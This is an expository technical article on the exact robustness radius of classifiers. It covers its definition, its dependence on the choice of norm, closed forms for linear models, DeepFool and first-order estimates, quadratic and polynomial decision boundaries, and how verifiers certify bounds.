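# The exact robustness radius of a classifier: closed-form and verification-based computation

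## What the robustness radius is

A classifier assigns an input, usually a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its robustness radius at an input is the largest distance the input can move, whatever the direction, without the predicted class changing. For some models and inputs, this radius is very small. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a neural network classifies as green once a single pixel is turned green. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example, and the radius is the distance to the nearest one.

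The radius depends on the model and the input, not on the attacker's skill. For a white-box model, one whose structure and parameters are fully known, one can in principle compute the radius exactly. This takes only a few lines of arithmetic for some models, but for large neural networks researchers usually settle for proven upper and lower bounds.

Most classifiers with k classes compute k scores, f_1(x) to f_k(x), and predict the class with the highest one. Write c(x) for that class. The robustness radius at x is then

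r(x) = inf { ‖d‖ : c(x + d) ≠ c(x) },

where d is the perturbation, the vector added to the input, and ‖d‖ is its size in some chosen norm. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, gave essentially this definition under this name, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, has the same formula.

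The definition uses an infimum (the greatest lower bound) because there may be no smallest perturbation that changes the class. For example, suppose inputs lie on a number line, with class A below 1 and class B above it, and the original input is 0. If the point 1 belongs to A, any move to the right of more than 1 changes the class but a move of exactly 1 does not, so there is no shortest move that changes the class. If the point 1 belongs to B, the shortest such move has length 1, but there is no largest safe distance. The infimum is 1 in both cases. If a classifier predicts the same class everywhere, no perturbation changes the class and the radius is infinite.

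The robustness radius has several names. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) calls it "pointwise robustness", and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) call it "minimum adversarial distortion" in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses "maximum safe radius", and Marro and Lombardi (2023) use "decision boundary distance" in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) treat "minimal distortion" and "robustness radius" as equivalent but prefer the second because it takes the defender's perspective.

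A computed value may not match the definition of the term used for it, though. The 2016 paper introduces pointwise robustness as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but its algorithm searches only the region around the input on which the network is linear, so the example it finds may not be the nearest. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) accordingly describes pointwise robustness as an upper bound.

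The idea is older than machine learning. Numerical analysts in the early 1960s, and control theorists from the 1980s, worked with a "stability radius", the size of the smallest perturbation that makes a stable system, such as a matrix or a polynomial, unstable. That perturbation usually changes the system itself, whereas the robustness radius measures changes to the input of a fixed classifier.

### Norms and dual norms

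The size of a perturbation depends on how its coordinates are combined. The l1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, the l2 norm is Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. Tjeng and colleagues list these three as the most common in work on adversarial examples. For inputs with two coordinates, the points within distance 1 of the origin form a diamond under l1, a disc under l2 and a square under l-infinity. The diamond lies inside the disc, which lies inside the square, and their boundaries all meet at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The robustness radius is how far the chosen shape can grow around the input before it touches a region with a different predicted class.

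Because of this nesting, the l-infinity radius is never larger than the l2 radius, which is never larger than the l1 radius. The three can differ greatly when the input has many coordinates. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. Raising every pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a perturbation of size 0.1 in l-infinity, 2.8 in l2 and 78.4 in l1. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) gives the example of an l1 perturbation of size 5, which has an l-infinity size of about 0.006 when spread evenly over an MNIST image. A perturbation of the same l1 size could instead turn five black pixels completely white. The choice of norm therefore also affects what the nearest adversarial example looks like. In that paper's pictures of a 9 that a network reads as a 4, the l1 version changes few pixels,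 unlike the l-infinity version.

Each norm has a dual norm, which bounds how much a linear function can change per unit of perturbation. Suppose that moving the input by d changes a score by w·d, where w = (3, −4), and that d has size at most ε.

- Under l-infinity, both coordinates can move by ε, each in the direction that helps, and the score rises by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε.
- Under l2, the best move points along w and gains 5ε.
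- Under l1, it pays to spend the whole budget on the coordinate with the larger weight, for a gain of 4ε.

The factors 7, 5 and 4 are the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms of w. The dual norm of w is the maximum of w·d over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ 1. The dual of the lp norm is the lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so l1 and l-infinity are dual to each other and l2 is its own dual. This follows from Hölder's inequality, |w·d| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖d‖_p, because some nonzero d always attains equality.

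Dual norms give a formula for a linear classifier's radius, which is a margin divided by a dual norm. They also explain Zhao's point that many tiny changes can add up in high dimensions. If each of 784 pixels has a weight of 0.01, an l-infinity perturbation of 0.1 can shift the score by 0.784, although no single pixel contributes more than 0.001.

### One problem per rival class

Let c be the predicted class at x. For each rival class j, the margin f_c − f_j measures how far c is ahead, and the prediction holds while every margin is positive. If the scores are continuous, a margin cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. An input on its way to another class must therefore cross a point where c ties with some rival. This turns the search for the radius into k − 1 separate distance problems:

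r(x) = min over j ≠ c of the distance from x to the surface { z : f_c(z) = f_j(z) }.

A rival class's score can rise to equal that of c and then fall without exceeding it, so the nearest tie may be closer than the nearest actual change of class. The definition therefore needs a convention for ties. Counting a tie as a change of class is the safe choice, because it can reduce the radius but never increase it.

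The decision boundary consists of points where the two *highest* scores are equal, but c and j can also tie while a third class scores higher. Suppose that along a line starting at t = 0, class A always scores 3, B scores t and C scores 2t. A and B tie at t = 3, but C scores 6 there, so the prediction is C just before and just after the tie. Each pairwise problem therefore seems to need a side condition for each remaining class to exclude such points.

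The minimum over rivals does not need these side conditions. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) prove this in Proposition 2.1 of *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, assuming that the scores are continuous and that c is the sole winner at x. Suppose z is the nearest point to x at which c ties with any rival, and suppose that some third class ℓ is ahead of c at z. Along the straight line from x to z, the margin of c over ℓ starts positive and ends negative, so by the intermediate value theorem it is zero somewhere strictly between the two. At that point, which is closer to x than z is, c ties with ℓ. This contradicts the choice of z. Hence the nearest tie lies on the true decision boundary. In the example, C ties with A at t = 1.5, before the spurious tie at t = 3, so the minimum over rivals gives 1.5.

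For a model with 1,000 classes, this leaves 999 problems, each with one equation instead of one equation and 998 inequalities. The argument depends on the scores being continuous. A decision tree's scores jump from one constant to another and may never tie, so trees require the original definition, which doesn't use ties.

### Correctness, scale and valid inputs

The definition does not refer to the true class of the input, so a misclassified image also has a radius, and a large one means only that the mistake is stable. Some researchers include correctness in the definition. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, define the radius as the distance to the nearest input whose prediction differs from the true label, which makes it zero wherever the model is already wrong. Wang and colleagues keep correctness separate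 from the radius and introduce the term "astuteness" for the fraction of examples that a classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least r. Keeping them separate makes it possible to compute the radius of a new input whose true class is unknown.

Robustness radius and correctness are still correlated. On a small MNIST network, Liu and colleagues found that the l-infinity radii their verifier could prove averaged 0.0227 for correctly classified test images and 0.0056 for misclassified ones. Those averages cover only ten images of each kind, but the pattern recurred on the other networks they trained. On a larger network, rejecting every input with a proved radius below 0.01 caught 75% of the misclassified images but also rejected 3% of the correctly classified ones. A small radius is therefore a useful warning of misclassification, but a larger one doesn't establish that the classification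 is correct, since a quarter of the misclassified images had radii above the threshold.

The radius is also specific to one input. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that a point deep inside the region of one class should have a large radius, while a tiny one may be acceptable for a point near the border between two classes. Wang and colleagues observe that only a constant classifier could have a positive minimum radius over all inputs, because any other classifier has a boundary with inputs arbitrarily close to it. Measures of a whole model's robustness, such as the share of test inputs whose radius exceeds 0.1, therefore describe a distribution or a test set.

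The radius also depends on the units of the input. A radius of 0.1 for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is harmless if everybody reports the scale. But when the inputs are of different kinds, such as a speed and an angle, the normalization determines how many metres per second count as much as one degree, and a different normalization can change which adversarial example is nearest. A perturbation that looks small on normalized inputs can also be large in raw units. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this was true of the perturbations in its own tests.

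Finally, the radius depends on whether the perturbed input must be a possible input. Tjeng and colleagues require perturbed pixels to stay between 0 and 1. Suppose two pixels have values 1 and 0.2, and the class changes once their sum exceeds 1.5. Without a range limit, raising both by 0.15 reaches the boundary, so the l-infinity radius is 0.15. With the limit, the first pixel cannot rise, so the second must rise by 0.3, and the radius is 0.3. A range limit removes candidate perturbations, so it can never shrink the radius. A method that ignores the limit therefore still gives a safe radius, but it may be too small.

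### Four grades of answer

The quality of the answer depends mostly on the model's structure. The best case is a closed form, a formula that gives the radius in a fixed number of standard operations without search.

The next kind of method is an efficient exact algorithm, which computes the answer step by step in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Restricting the model makes such an algorithm possible. For example, Marro and Lombardi mention a polynomial-time method for classifiers that threshold a polynomial of degree 2.

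Below that is exact search that may take exponential time. ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, t), fall into this group, and the problem is NP-hard for them. The search can be slow even for small networks. Liu and colleagues report that checking whether one image was safe at one given distance took an average of 11 seconds on a network of about 100 neurons. For a convolutional network several times larger, they had no exact radii after several days of computation.

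A certified lower bound on the radius is a distance within which the prediction provably does not change. The size of any perturbation found to change the prediction is an upper bound. If the lower bound is 0.02 and an attack succeeds at 0.05, the radius lies somewhere between, and narrowing the gap requires either proving a larger lower bound or finding a smaller perturbation that changes the prediction. Treating a failed attack as a lower bound is a serious mistake, because the failure does not prove that no such perturbation exists. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) uses "robust radius" for the exact value and "certified radius" for the proved lower bound.

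Many of the exact and certified values come from verifiers, programs that take a distance ε and try to prove that no perturbation up to that size changes the class. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines two properties of verifiers, soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if the property being checked holds whenever it returns "holds". Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated.

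Incomplete verifiers use a simplified outer approximation of the network's possible outputs. If the approximation contains no change of class, the network is safe. If it does contain one, the cause may be a real adversarial example or just slack in the approximation, and *FAME* (2026) calls this a "don't know" state. Such a verifier never approves an unsafe ε, so the largest ε it approves is a certified lower bound on the exact radius. With a sound and complete verifier, one can compute the exact radius to any desired precision by repeatedly halving the range of candidate distances, as *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes.

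However, a complete verifier is guaranteed to answer every question only if it has unlimited time. Tjeng and colleagues point out that under a time limit it leaves some questions unanswered, as an incomplete verifier does. A longer limit lets it answer more of them, whereas extra time doesn't help a method whose approximation is too loose.

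## Linear classifiers

The robustness radius of a linear classifier has a closed form, and many methods for more complicated models build on it. With two classes, a linear model computes a single score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. It predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points with score zero, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. The radius in the lp norm is the distance from x to this boundary:

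r(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The numerator is how far the score must move, and the denominator is the dual norm of w.

To prove the formula, suppose a perturbation d brings the score to zero or past it. Then |w·d| is at least |f(x)|, so by Hölder's inequality ‖d‖_p is at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, and no smaller perturbation can change the class. It remains to find a perturbation of exactly this size that reaches the boundary. For p > 1, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give one whose coordinates are

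d_i = −f(x) · sign(w_i) |w_i|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^q.

Multiplying each d_i by w_i and summing gives w·d = −f(x), so the new score is zero, and a short calculation confirms that ‖d‖_p = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q. For p = 1, changing only the coordinate with the largest weight is enough. The result predates research on adversarial examples; *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits it to a 1997 paper by Melachrinoudis.

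Take w = (3, 4), b = −2 and x = (2, 1). The score is 6 + 4 − 2 = 8.

- In l2, the radius is 8/5 = 1.6. The nearest boundary point is x − (8/25)(3, 4) = (1.04, −0.28).
- In l-infinity, the radius is 8/7 ≈ 1.14. Both coordinates fall by 8/7, to (0.86, −0.14).
- In l1, the radius is 8/4 = 2. Only the second coordinate moves, and the nearest point is (2, −1).

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the formula geometrically, by growing a ball around x until it touches the boundary. In two dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, and it touches the boundary at a corner.

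The score alone does not determine the radius. Multiplying w and b by 10 raises a score of 8 to 80 but does not move the decision boundary, so the radius stays the same.

Risse and colleagues prove that, for a fixed two-class linear model, changing the norm multiplies every input's radius by the same constant. With weights (3, 4), every l-infinity radius is 5/7 of the l2 radius, so inputs rank in the same order under both norms. The ranking of different models can still depend on the norm. Suppose that at some input one model has weights (3, 4) and score 9, and another has weights (5, 0) and score 8. The first has the larger l2 radius (1.8 against 1.6), but the second has the larger l-infinity radius (1.6 against 1.29).

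### More than two classes

A linear model with k classes has a weight vector w_j and a constant b_j for each class. The margin of the predicted class c over a rival j is then also linear, with weight vector w_c − w_j, so the two-class formula gives the distance to each tie. Taking the minimum over rivals gives

r(x) = min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes this geometrically. The inputs that the model assigns to c form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and the radius is the distance from x to the nearest face. The norms in the denominators do not depend on x, so one can compute them once and reuse them for every input.

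The nearest face may belong to a class other than the runner-up. Suppose c scores 1.8 above rival A, with weight difference (1, 0), and 8 above rival B, with weight difference (3, 4). In l2, A is 1.8 away and B is 1.6 away, so B is nearer even though its score is much lower. In l1, the distances are 1.8 and 2, so A is nearer. The nearest rival can therefore change with the norm, and the constant ratio between norms no longer holds with more than two classes.

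Computing the exact radius also requires subtracting the weight vectors before taking the norm. If w_c = (103, 4) and w_j = (100, 0), the difference has l2 norm 5, while the two separate norms add up to about 203. Dividing the margin by 203 would still give a certified lower bound, but one about 40 times smaller than the exact radius.

### Limits on the input

The formula assumes that inputs can take any real values. If both coordinates in the worked example must be non-negative, the point (1.04, −0.28) is not allowed. Only the part of the boundary between (2/3, 0) and (0, 1/2) remains, and its nearest point to (2, 1) is (2/3, 0). The l2 radius rises from 1.6 to √((4/3)² + 1²) = 5/3. The l-infinity radius rises to 4/3 and the l1 radius to 7/3.

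Finding the unrestricted point and then clipping it to the allowed range can leave the class unchanged. Here, clipping gives (1.04, 0), where the score is still 1.12 and the class has not changed. *SparseFool* (2018), an attack that alters few pixels, includes a check for this problem.

The correct calculation is to minimize ‖d‖ subject to w·d = −f(x) and to the limits on each coordinate of x + d. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also global and the answer is still exact. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) shows how to solve it for l1, l2 and l-infinity in time proportional to n log n, where n is the number of coordinates, which is roughly the time needed to sort them.

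For l2, the method moves the input straight towards the boundary and freezes each coordinate when it reaches its limit. In the example, the input moves from (2, 1) in the direction −(3, 4) until the second coordinate hits zero at (1.25, 0), where the score is 1.75. Only the first coordinate can then move, and the input reaches the boundary at (2/3, 0). The algorithm sorts the coordinates by when they hit their limits to determine which ones are still free at each stage.

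Sometimes no input within the limits reaches the boundary. With b = +2 instead of −2, every non-negative input has a score of at least 2, so the radius is infinite. When every coordinate has an upper and a lower limit, a quick test is to set each one to whichever limit reduces the margin. Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that if the margin is still positive there, no allowed input reaches that boundary.

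With several classes, one solves this problem for each rival class and takes the smallest result. The rivals can still be treated separately because the line segment between any two allowed inputs stays within the limits. If pixels must take whole-number values, as in an ordinary image file, the segment can pass through inputs that aren't allowed, so the problem is no longer convex. The unrestricted formula still gives a certified lower bound.

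### Which models the formula covers

Logistic regression passes a linear score through an S-shaped function to get a probability. This function is increasing and equals one half at zero, so the probability exceeds one half exactly when the score is positive, and the formula applies unchanged. A different probability threshold only changes b. With many classes, softmax turns the linear scores into probabilities without changing their order, so one can work with the scores directly.

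Linear discriminant analysis models each class as a Gaussian distribution and assumes that all classes share a covariance matrix. The quadratic terms in the scores then cancel, so the margins are linear in the input. If the covariance matrices differ, the boundaries are curved and the formula for linear classifiers no longer applies.

Training a linear support vector machine produces a weight for each of a set of training examples. In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella (2019) first combine these weighted examples into a single vector w, then apply the two-class formula. With more classes, the calculation depends on how the model combines its two-class parts. The many-class formula holds if the model trains one scorer per class and picks the highest score. But Ranzato and Zanella describe the most common approach as one-versus-one voting, where a separate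 classifier for each pair of classes casts a vote. The prediction can then stay the same when the predicted class loses one vote, or change because of a vote between two other classes. If the predicted class wins all its pairwise votes, the distance to the nearest of those pairwise boundaries is a certified lower bound on the radius, but not necessarily the radius itself.

Many image classifiers compute a feature vector φ(x) with a trained network and then apply a linear classifier to it. For these classifiers, the formula gives the exact distance from φ(x) to the boundary in feature space, not the distance from x to the boundary in input space. If φ multiplies its input by 10, a feature distance of 1 corresponds to an input distance of 0.1. The nearest boundary point in feature space also may not correspond to any input. For example, if the features are outputs of ReLU units, they cannot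 be negative, so no image has the feature vector (1.04, −0.28).

If φ has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance s moves the features by at most L·s, so the feature distance divided by L is a certified lower bound on the input radius. When φ is linear, folding it into the weights gives the exact radius instead of a bound. If φ divides each input coordinate by its standard deviation, as is common, this means dividing each weight by the same number, and the resulting radius is in the original units.

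### The first-order estimate and DeepFool

A smooth nonlinear margin g = f_c − f_j looks almost linear close to x, with its gradient ∇g(x) in the role of w. This suggests the first-order estimate

|g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖_q,

again taking the minimum over rivals. It is cheap to compute, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because the gradient at x does not determine how steep the margin is on the way to the boundary.

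When the score g is nonlinear, the linear estimate of the radius, |g(t)|/|g′(t)|, can be too small or too large. For example, a model with one input coordinate and score g(t) = t² − 1 has boundary points at −1 and 1. At t = 2, the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the estimate is 0.75, but the radius is 1. At t = 0.5, the score is −0.75 and the slope is 1, so the estimate is again 0.75, but the radius is 0.5. At t = 0, the slope is zero, so the estimate is infinite, but the radius is 1.

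Hein and Andriushchenko obtain a certified lower bound by replacing the gradient at x with the largest gradient within some distance R. The bound is the smaller of R and the margin at x divided by the norm of that largest gradient, and one can choose R to maximize it. At t = 0.5, the steepest slope within R is 1 + 2R, and the best choice of R gives a certified radius of about 0.41. For a large network, the main difficulty is bounding the gradient over a whole region.

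A ReLU network is exactly linear on a region around almost every input. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) prove that the first-order estimate is exact if it is no larger than the distance from x to the edge of this region. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a certified lower bound. These regions are usually tiny in normally trained networks, so Croce and colleagues trained networks to have larger ones. They could then compute the exact radius for up to 99% of test inputs, depending on the dataset.

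DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced, applies the first-order estimate repeatedly. At each step it

1. replaces every margin with its linear approximation at the current point;
2. finds the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries, using the many-class formula;
3. moves to the closest point on that boundary.

The algorithm stops when the predicted class changes. Because the steps may converge to the boundary without crossing it, it lengthens the total perturbation by 2% at the end. In the one-dimensional example, the steps from t = 2 lead to 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003, and the extra 2% carries the point across the boundary. From t = 0.5, the first step crosses the boundary and lands at 1.25, so the algorithm stops with a perturbation of 0.75, which is 50% larger than necessary.

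Unlike the one-step estimate, the size of DeepFool's perturbation is an upper bound on the radius whenever the final point actually has a different class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found much smaller perturbations with DeepFool than with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's l2 norm with DeepFool and 4.7% with the fast gradient sign method.

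DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point to the approximate boundary, and Croce and Hein point out that nothing in the procedure keeps the result close to the original input. At the true nearest point in l2, the perturbation must meet a smooth boundary at a right angle. *SuperDeepFool* (2023) gives conditions under which DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary, but those conditions do not guarantee a right angle, so the method adds a projection step to bring the perturbation closer to one. Even a right angle would not prove that the point is nearest, since another part of the boundary could be closer.

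### When the gradient direction is good enough

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the error of a related estimate. Instead of the ratio of margin to gradient, they follow the gradient direction from x in a straight line and measure the distance t(x) at which it first meets the boundary. This takes a one-dimensional search, for example by repeated halving. Since the line ends on the boundary, t(x) can never be smaller than the l2 radius r(x). Their theorem says that close to the boundary it is not much larger either:

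t(x)/ρ ≤ r(x) ≤ t(x),

for a chosen factor ρ between √2 and 2 and every x within some distance σ of the boundary.

The proof assumes that the margin is infinitely differentiable, that its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, and that the margin is positive outside some large ball, so the boundary is bounded. When x is close enough to the boundary, the gradient at x points almost directly at the nearest boundary point, and the boundary there is almost flat. A line from x along the gradient must therefore meet the boundary within a short distance.

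The distance σ depends on how quickly the gradient changes. For ρ ≈ 1.46, the value that maximizes the guaranteed σ, σ is at least about 0.13 times the smallest gradient norm near the boundary divided by the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has a zero Hessian, so σ is infinite. With many classes, the argument applies to each margin separately, and the smallest σ applies overall.

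ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere, so Brau and colleagues have to treat them as approximations of smooth functions. They cannot compute σ for a real network, so they estimate it from test images, using a slower attack to approximate the true radii. For ρ ≈ 1.46, their better search strategy gave an estimated σ of 0.59 on a network for MNIST digits and 0.13 on one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The average distances to the boundary, estimated with the slower attack, were 1.33 and 0.49, so a typical image was too far from the boundary for the guarantee to apply.

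Brau and colleagues then ran four attacks, limiting each perturbation to t(x)/ρ. If the estimates of σ were right, every attack on an image within σ of the boundary should have failed. All such attacks failed on the MNIST network and on one trained on traffic signs, but Brau and colleagues report one success on CIFAR-10 and one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The inequality is a theorem, but t(x)/ρ is not a certified lower bound when σ is estimated from test images.

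## Quadratic and polynomial boundaries

If a classifier models each class as a Gaussian distribution with its own covariance matrix, the margin of the predicted class c over a rival j is quadratic:

g(z) = zᵀAz + v·z + s,

where the matrix A is half the difference between the inverse covariance matrices of j and c, v is a vector and s a constant. The boundary g(z) = 0 is a quadric. With two inputs this is usually an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola. In the l2 norm, finding the nearest point on a quadric comes down to solving one equation in one unknown.

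### From n unknowns to one

At the nearest boundary point z, the line back to the input x meets the boundary at a right angle, so z − x is a multiple of the gradient of g. Writing λ for the unknown multiplier gives the Lagrange conditions:

z − x + λ(2Az + v) = 0 and g(z) = 0.

These are n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns, and the matrix A couples them. Rotating the coordinates to line up with the eigenvectors of A removes the coupling, and a rotation leaves l2 distances unchanged. In the new coordinates A is diagonal, with entries a_1 to a_n, and the first condition becomes

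z_i = (x_i − λv_i) / (1 + 2λa_i).

Every coordinate now depends only on λ, so substituting the coordinates into g(z) = 0 leaves a single equation in λ, which usually has several roots. Each real root gives a critical point, a boundary point where the right-angle condition holds. Most critical points are not the nearest boundary point.

We can find the right root by increasing λ from 0, where z = x and the margin is positive. As long as every 1 + 2λa_i stays positive, the margin at z keeps falling, so this range contains at most one root, and bisection finds it if it exists.

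The rotation takes about n³ operations and is done once per pair of classes. Each trial value of λ then takes about n operations. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) uses the same idea to project many points onto one ellipsoid, with Newton's method in place of halving. Chernov and Ma's *Least squares fitting* extends a fast projection method for ellipses and ellipsoids to other quadrics, and Van Hoorebeeck and Absil's *Quadproj* (2022) provides a Python package for projecting onto quadrics. The geometry in these works is the same, though they aren't about classifiers.

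### An ellipse with four critical points

Take the margin g(z) = 1 − z1²/4 − z2², whose boundary is an ellipse that extends 2 units from the centre horizontally and 1 unit vertically. Let the input be (1, 0), where the margin is 0.75. The Lagrange conditions are

z1(1 − λ/2) = 1, z2(1 − 2λ) = 0 and z1²/4 + z2² = 1.

The middle equation holds if z2 = 0 or if λ = 1/2. Setting z2 = 0 gives the two ends of the ellipse, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), at distances 1 and 3. Setting λ = 1/2 gives z1 = 4/3 and then z2 = ±√5/3. Both of these points are √(1/9 + 5/9) = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816 away, and the radius is the smallest of these distances, 0.816.

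The gradient at (1, 0) has length 0.5, so the first-order estimate is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, almost twice the radius. A straight line along the gradient meets the boundary at (2, 0), at a distance of 1, which is still too large. The gradient points along the long axis of the ellipse, while the nearest boundary points lie well off that axis.

A naive root finder can also fail on this input. The second coordinate is z2 = 0/(1 − 2λ), which a program would normally evaluate as zero. The one-variable equation then has only the roots λ = 1 and λ = 3, and the program reports an unsafe radius of 1. The correct solution has λ = 1/2, where the formula becomes 0/0. If λ reaches such a value before the margin reaches zero, the program must leave the affected coordinate free and solve for it using the boundary equation.

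Moving the input to (1, 0.1) removes the difficulty. Bisection then gives λ ≈ 0.435, a nearest point of about (1.278, 0.769) and a radius of 0.725.

In *Explicit minimisation of a convex quadratic under a general quadratic constraint*, Albers, Critchley and Gower solve every case of this problem, including the degenerate ones, in terms of at most one specified real root of a known polynomial. They also note that the set of solutions can be unstable. For example, moving an input from slightly above (1, 0) to slightly below it moves the nearest boundary point from the upper half of the ellipse to the lower half. The radius doesn't jump, because it can never change by more than the distance the input moves.

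### Why the quadratic problem is tractable

An ellipse is not a convex set, and a search along it can stop at a point that is not the closest to the input. For the input (1, 0.1), a search that moves along the lower half towards closer points ends at about (1.40, −0.71). No neighbouring boundary point is closer, but this point is 0.907 from the input, while the closest boundary point is 0.725 away.

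The multiplier λ makes it possible to rule out such mistakes. Consider the expression

½‖z − x‖² + λg(z).

On the boundary, g(z) is zero, so the expression equals half the squared distance. If no 1 + 2λa_i is negative, the expression is convex over the whole space, so its minimum is easy to find and is a lower bound on half the squared distance to any boundary point. For the input (1, 0) and λ = 1/2, the z2² terms cancel and leave ½(z1 − 1)² + ½ − z1²/8. The minimum is 1/3, at z1 = 4/3. Every boundary point is therefore at least √(2/3) from the input, and the two points found above are exactly that far away.

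A suitable λ exists for every quadratic margin that takes both signs. This follows from the S-lemma, which Yakubovich proved in 1971 for problems with one quadratic inequality and which Xia, Wang and Sheu (2014), in *S-Lemma with Equality and Its Applications*, extend to a quadratic equation, the form needed for a boundary. For a constraint that takes both signs, their version can fail only if the constraint is linear and the function to be minimized curves downwards in exactly one direction. This exception doesn't apply here because a squared distance never curves downwards.

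Checking whether the margin stays positive everywhere within l2 distance ε means minimizing a quadratic function over a ball, which is called the trust-region subproblem in optimization. Wang and Xia (2014) note in *Strong Duality for Generalized Trust Region Subproblem* that this problem also has strong duality, meaning that the best lower bound obtainable from a multiplier equals the true minimum.

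### The l-infinity norm is much harder

These results all depend on having a single quadratic constraint. An l-infinity ball instead imposes a separate limit on each coordinate, and rotating the coordinates changes l-infinity distances. Pixel range limits also constrain each coordinate separately, so they cause the same problem even in l2.

For l-infinity, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for degree-2 polynomial threshold functions, which are classifiers that output the sign of a quadratic polynomial. It does not compute the exact radius. Given an input with n coordinates and a distance δ, it does at least one of two things, with a probability as close to 1 as the user chooses:

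- it finds an adversarial example within Cδ√(log n), where C is a constant;
- it certifies that there is none within δ.

The algorithm replaces each coordinate of the perturbation with a vector of length at most δ, and each product of two coordinates with the inner product of their vectors. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that computers can solve efficiently. Every real perturbation corresponds to some choice of vectors, so if no choice of vectors flips the polynomial's sign, no perturbation within δ does either, and the radius is at least δ. Otherwise, the algorithm uses random Gaussian numbers to turn the vectors back into coordinates. This preserves the polynomial's value on average, but some coordinates may exceed δ, which is where the factor √(log n) comes from.

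Running the algorithm at a series of distances gives a certified lower bound and an upper bound on the radius that differ by a factor of order √(log n). For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, this factor is about 2.6 times the constant C.

Checking l-infinity robustness exactly is NP-hard for quadratic classifiers, because maximizing a quadratic over a cube can encode a choice between −1 and 1 for every variable. A much better approximation factor is also unlikely. Awasthi and colleagues show that even for simple quadratics, a smaller factor would improve on the best known approximation for this well-studied maximization problem. No polynomial-time algorithm for the exact l-infinity radius exists unless P = NP, although computing the exact l2 radius of the same classifier takes little more than an eigenvalue calculation.

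### Counting critical points

Polynomial neural networks use a power t^d (where d is a whole number, not a perturbation) instead of max(0, t) as the activation function, so every score is a polynomial in the inputs. With squared activations and one hidden layer, the boundaries are quadrics. Cubic activations or more layers give boundaries of higher degree, for which the argument with λ fails. If g has degree 3, then for any nonzero λ, ½‖z − x‖² + λg(z) falls to minus infinity along some line, so it gives no lower bound. The alternative is to find all the critical points and compare their distances.

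Draisma, Horobeţ and colleagues (2013), in *The Euclidean Distance Degree of an Algebraic Variety*, introduced the Euclidean distance degree, or ED degree, of a boundary, which is the number of complex critical points of the squared distance from a typical input. Including points with complex coordinates makes the count the same for almost all inputs. The ellipse has ED degree 4. From (1, 0), all four critical points are real. From (10, 0), the two ends of the ellipse are still critical points, but the other two are (40/3, ±6.59i), which are not possible inputs.

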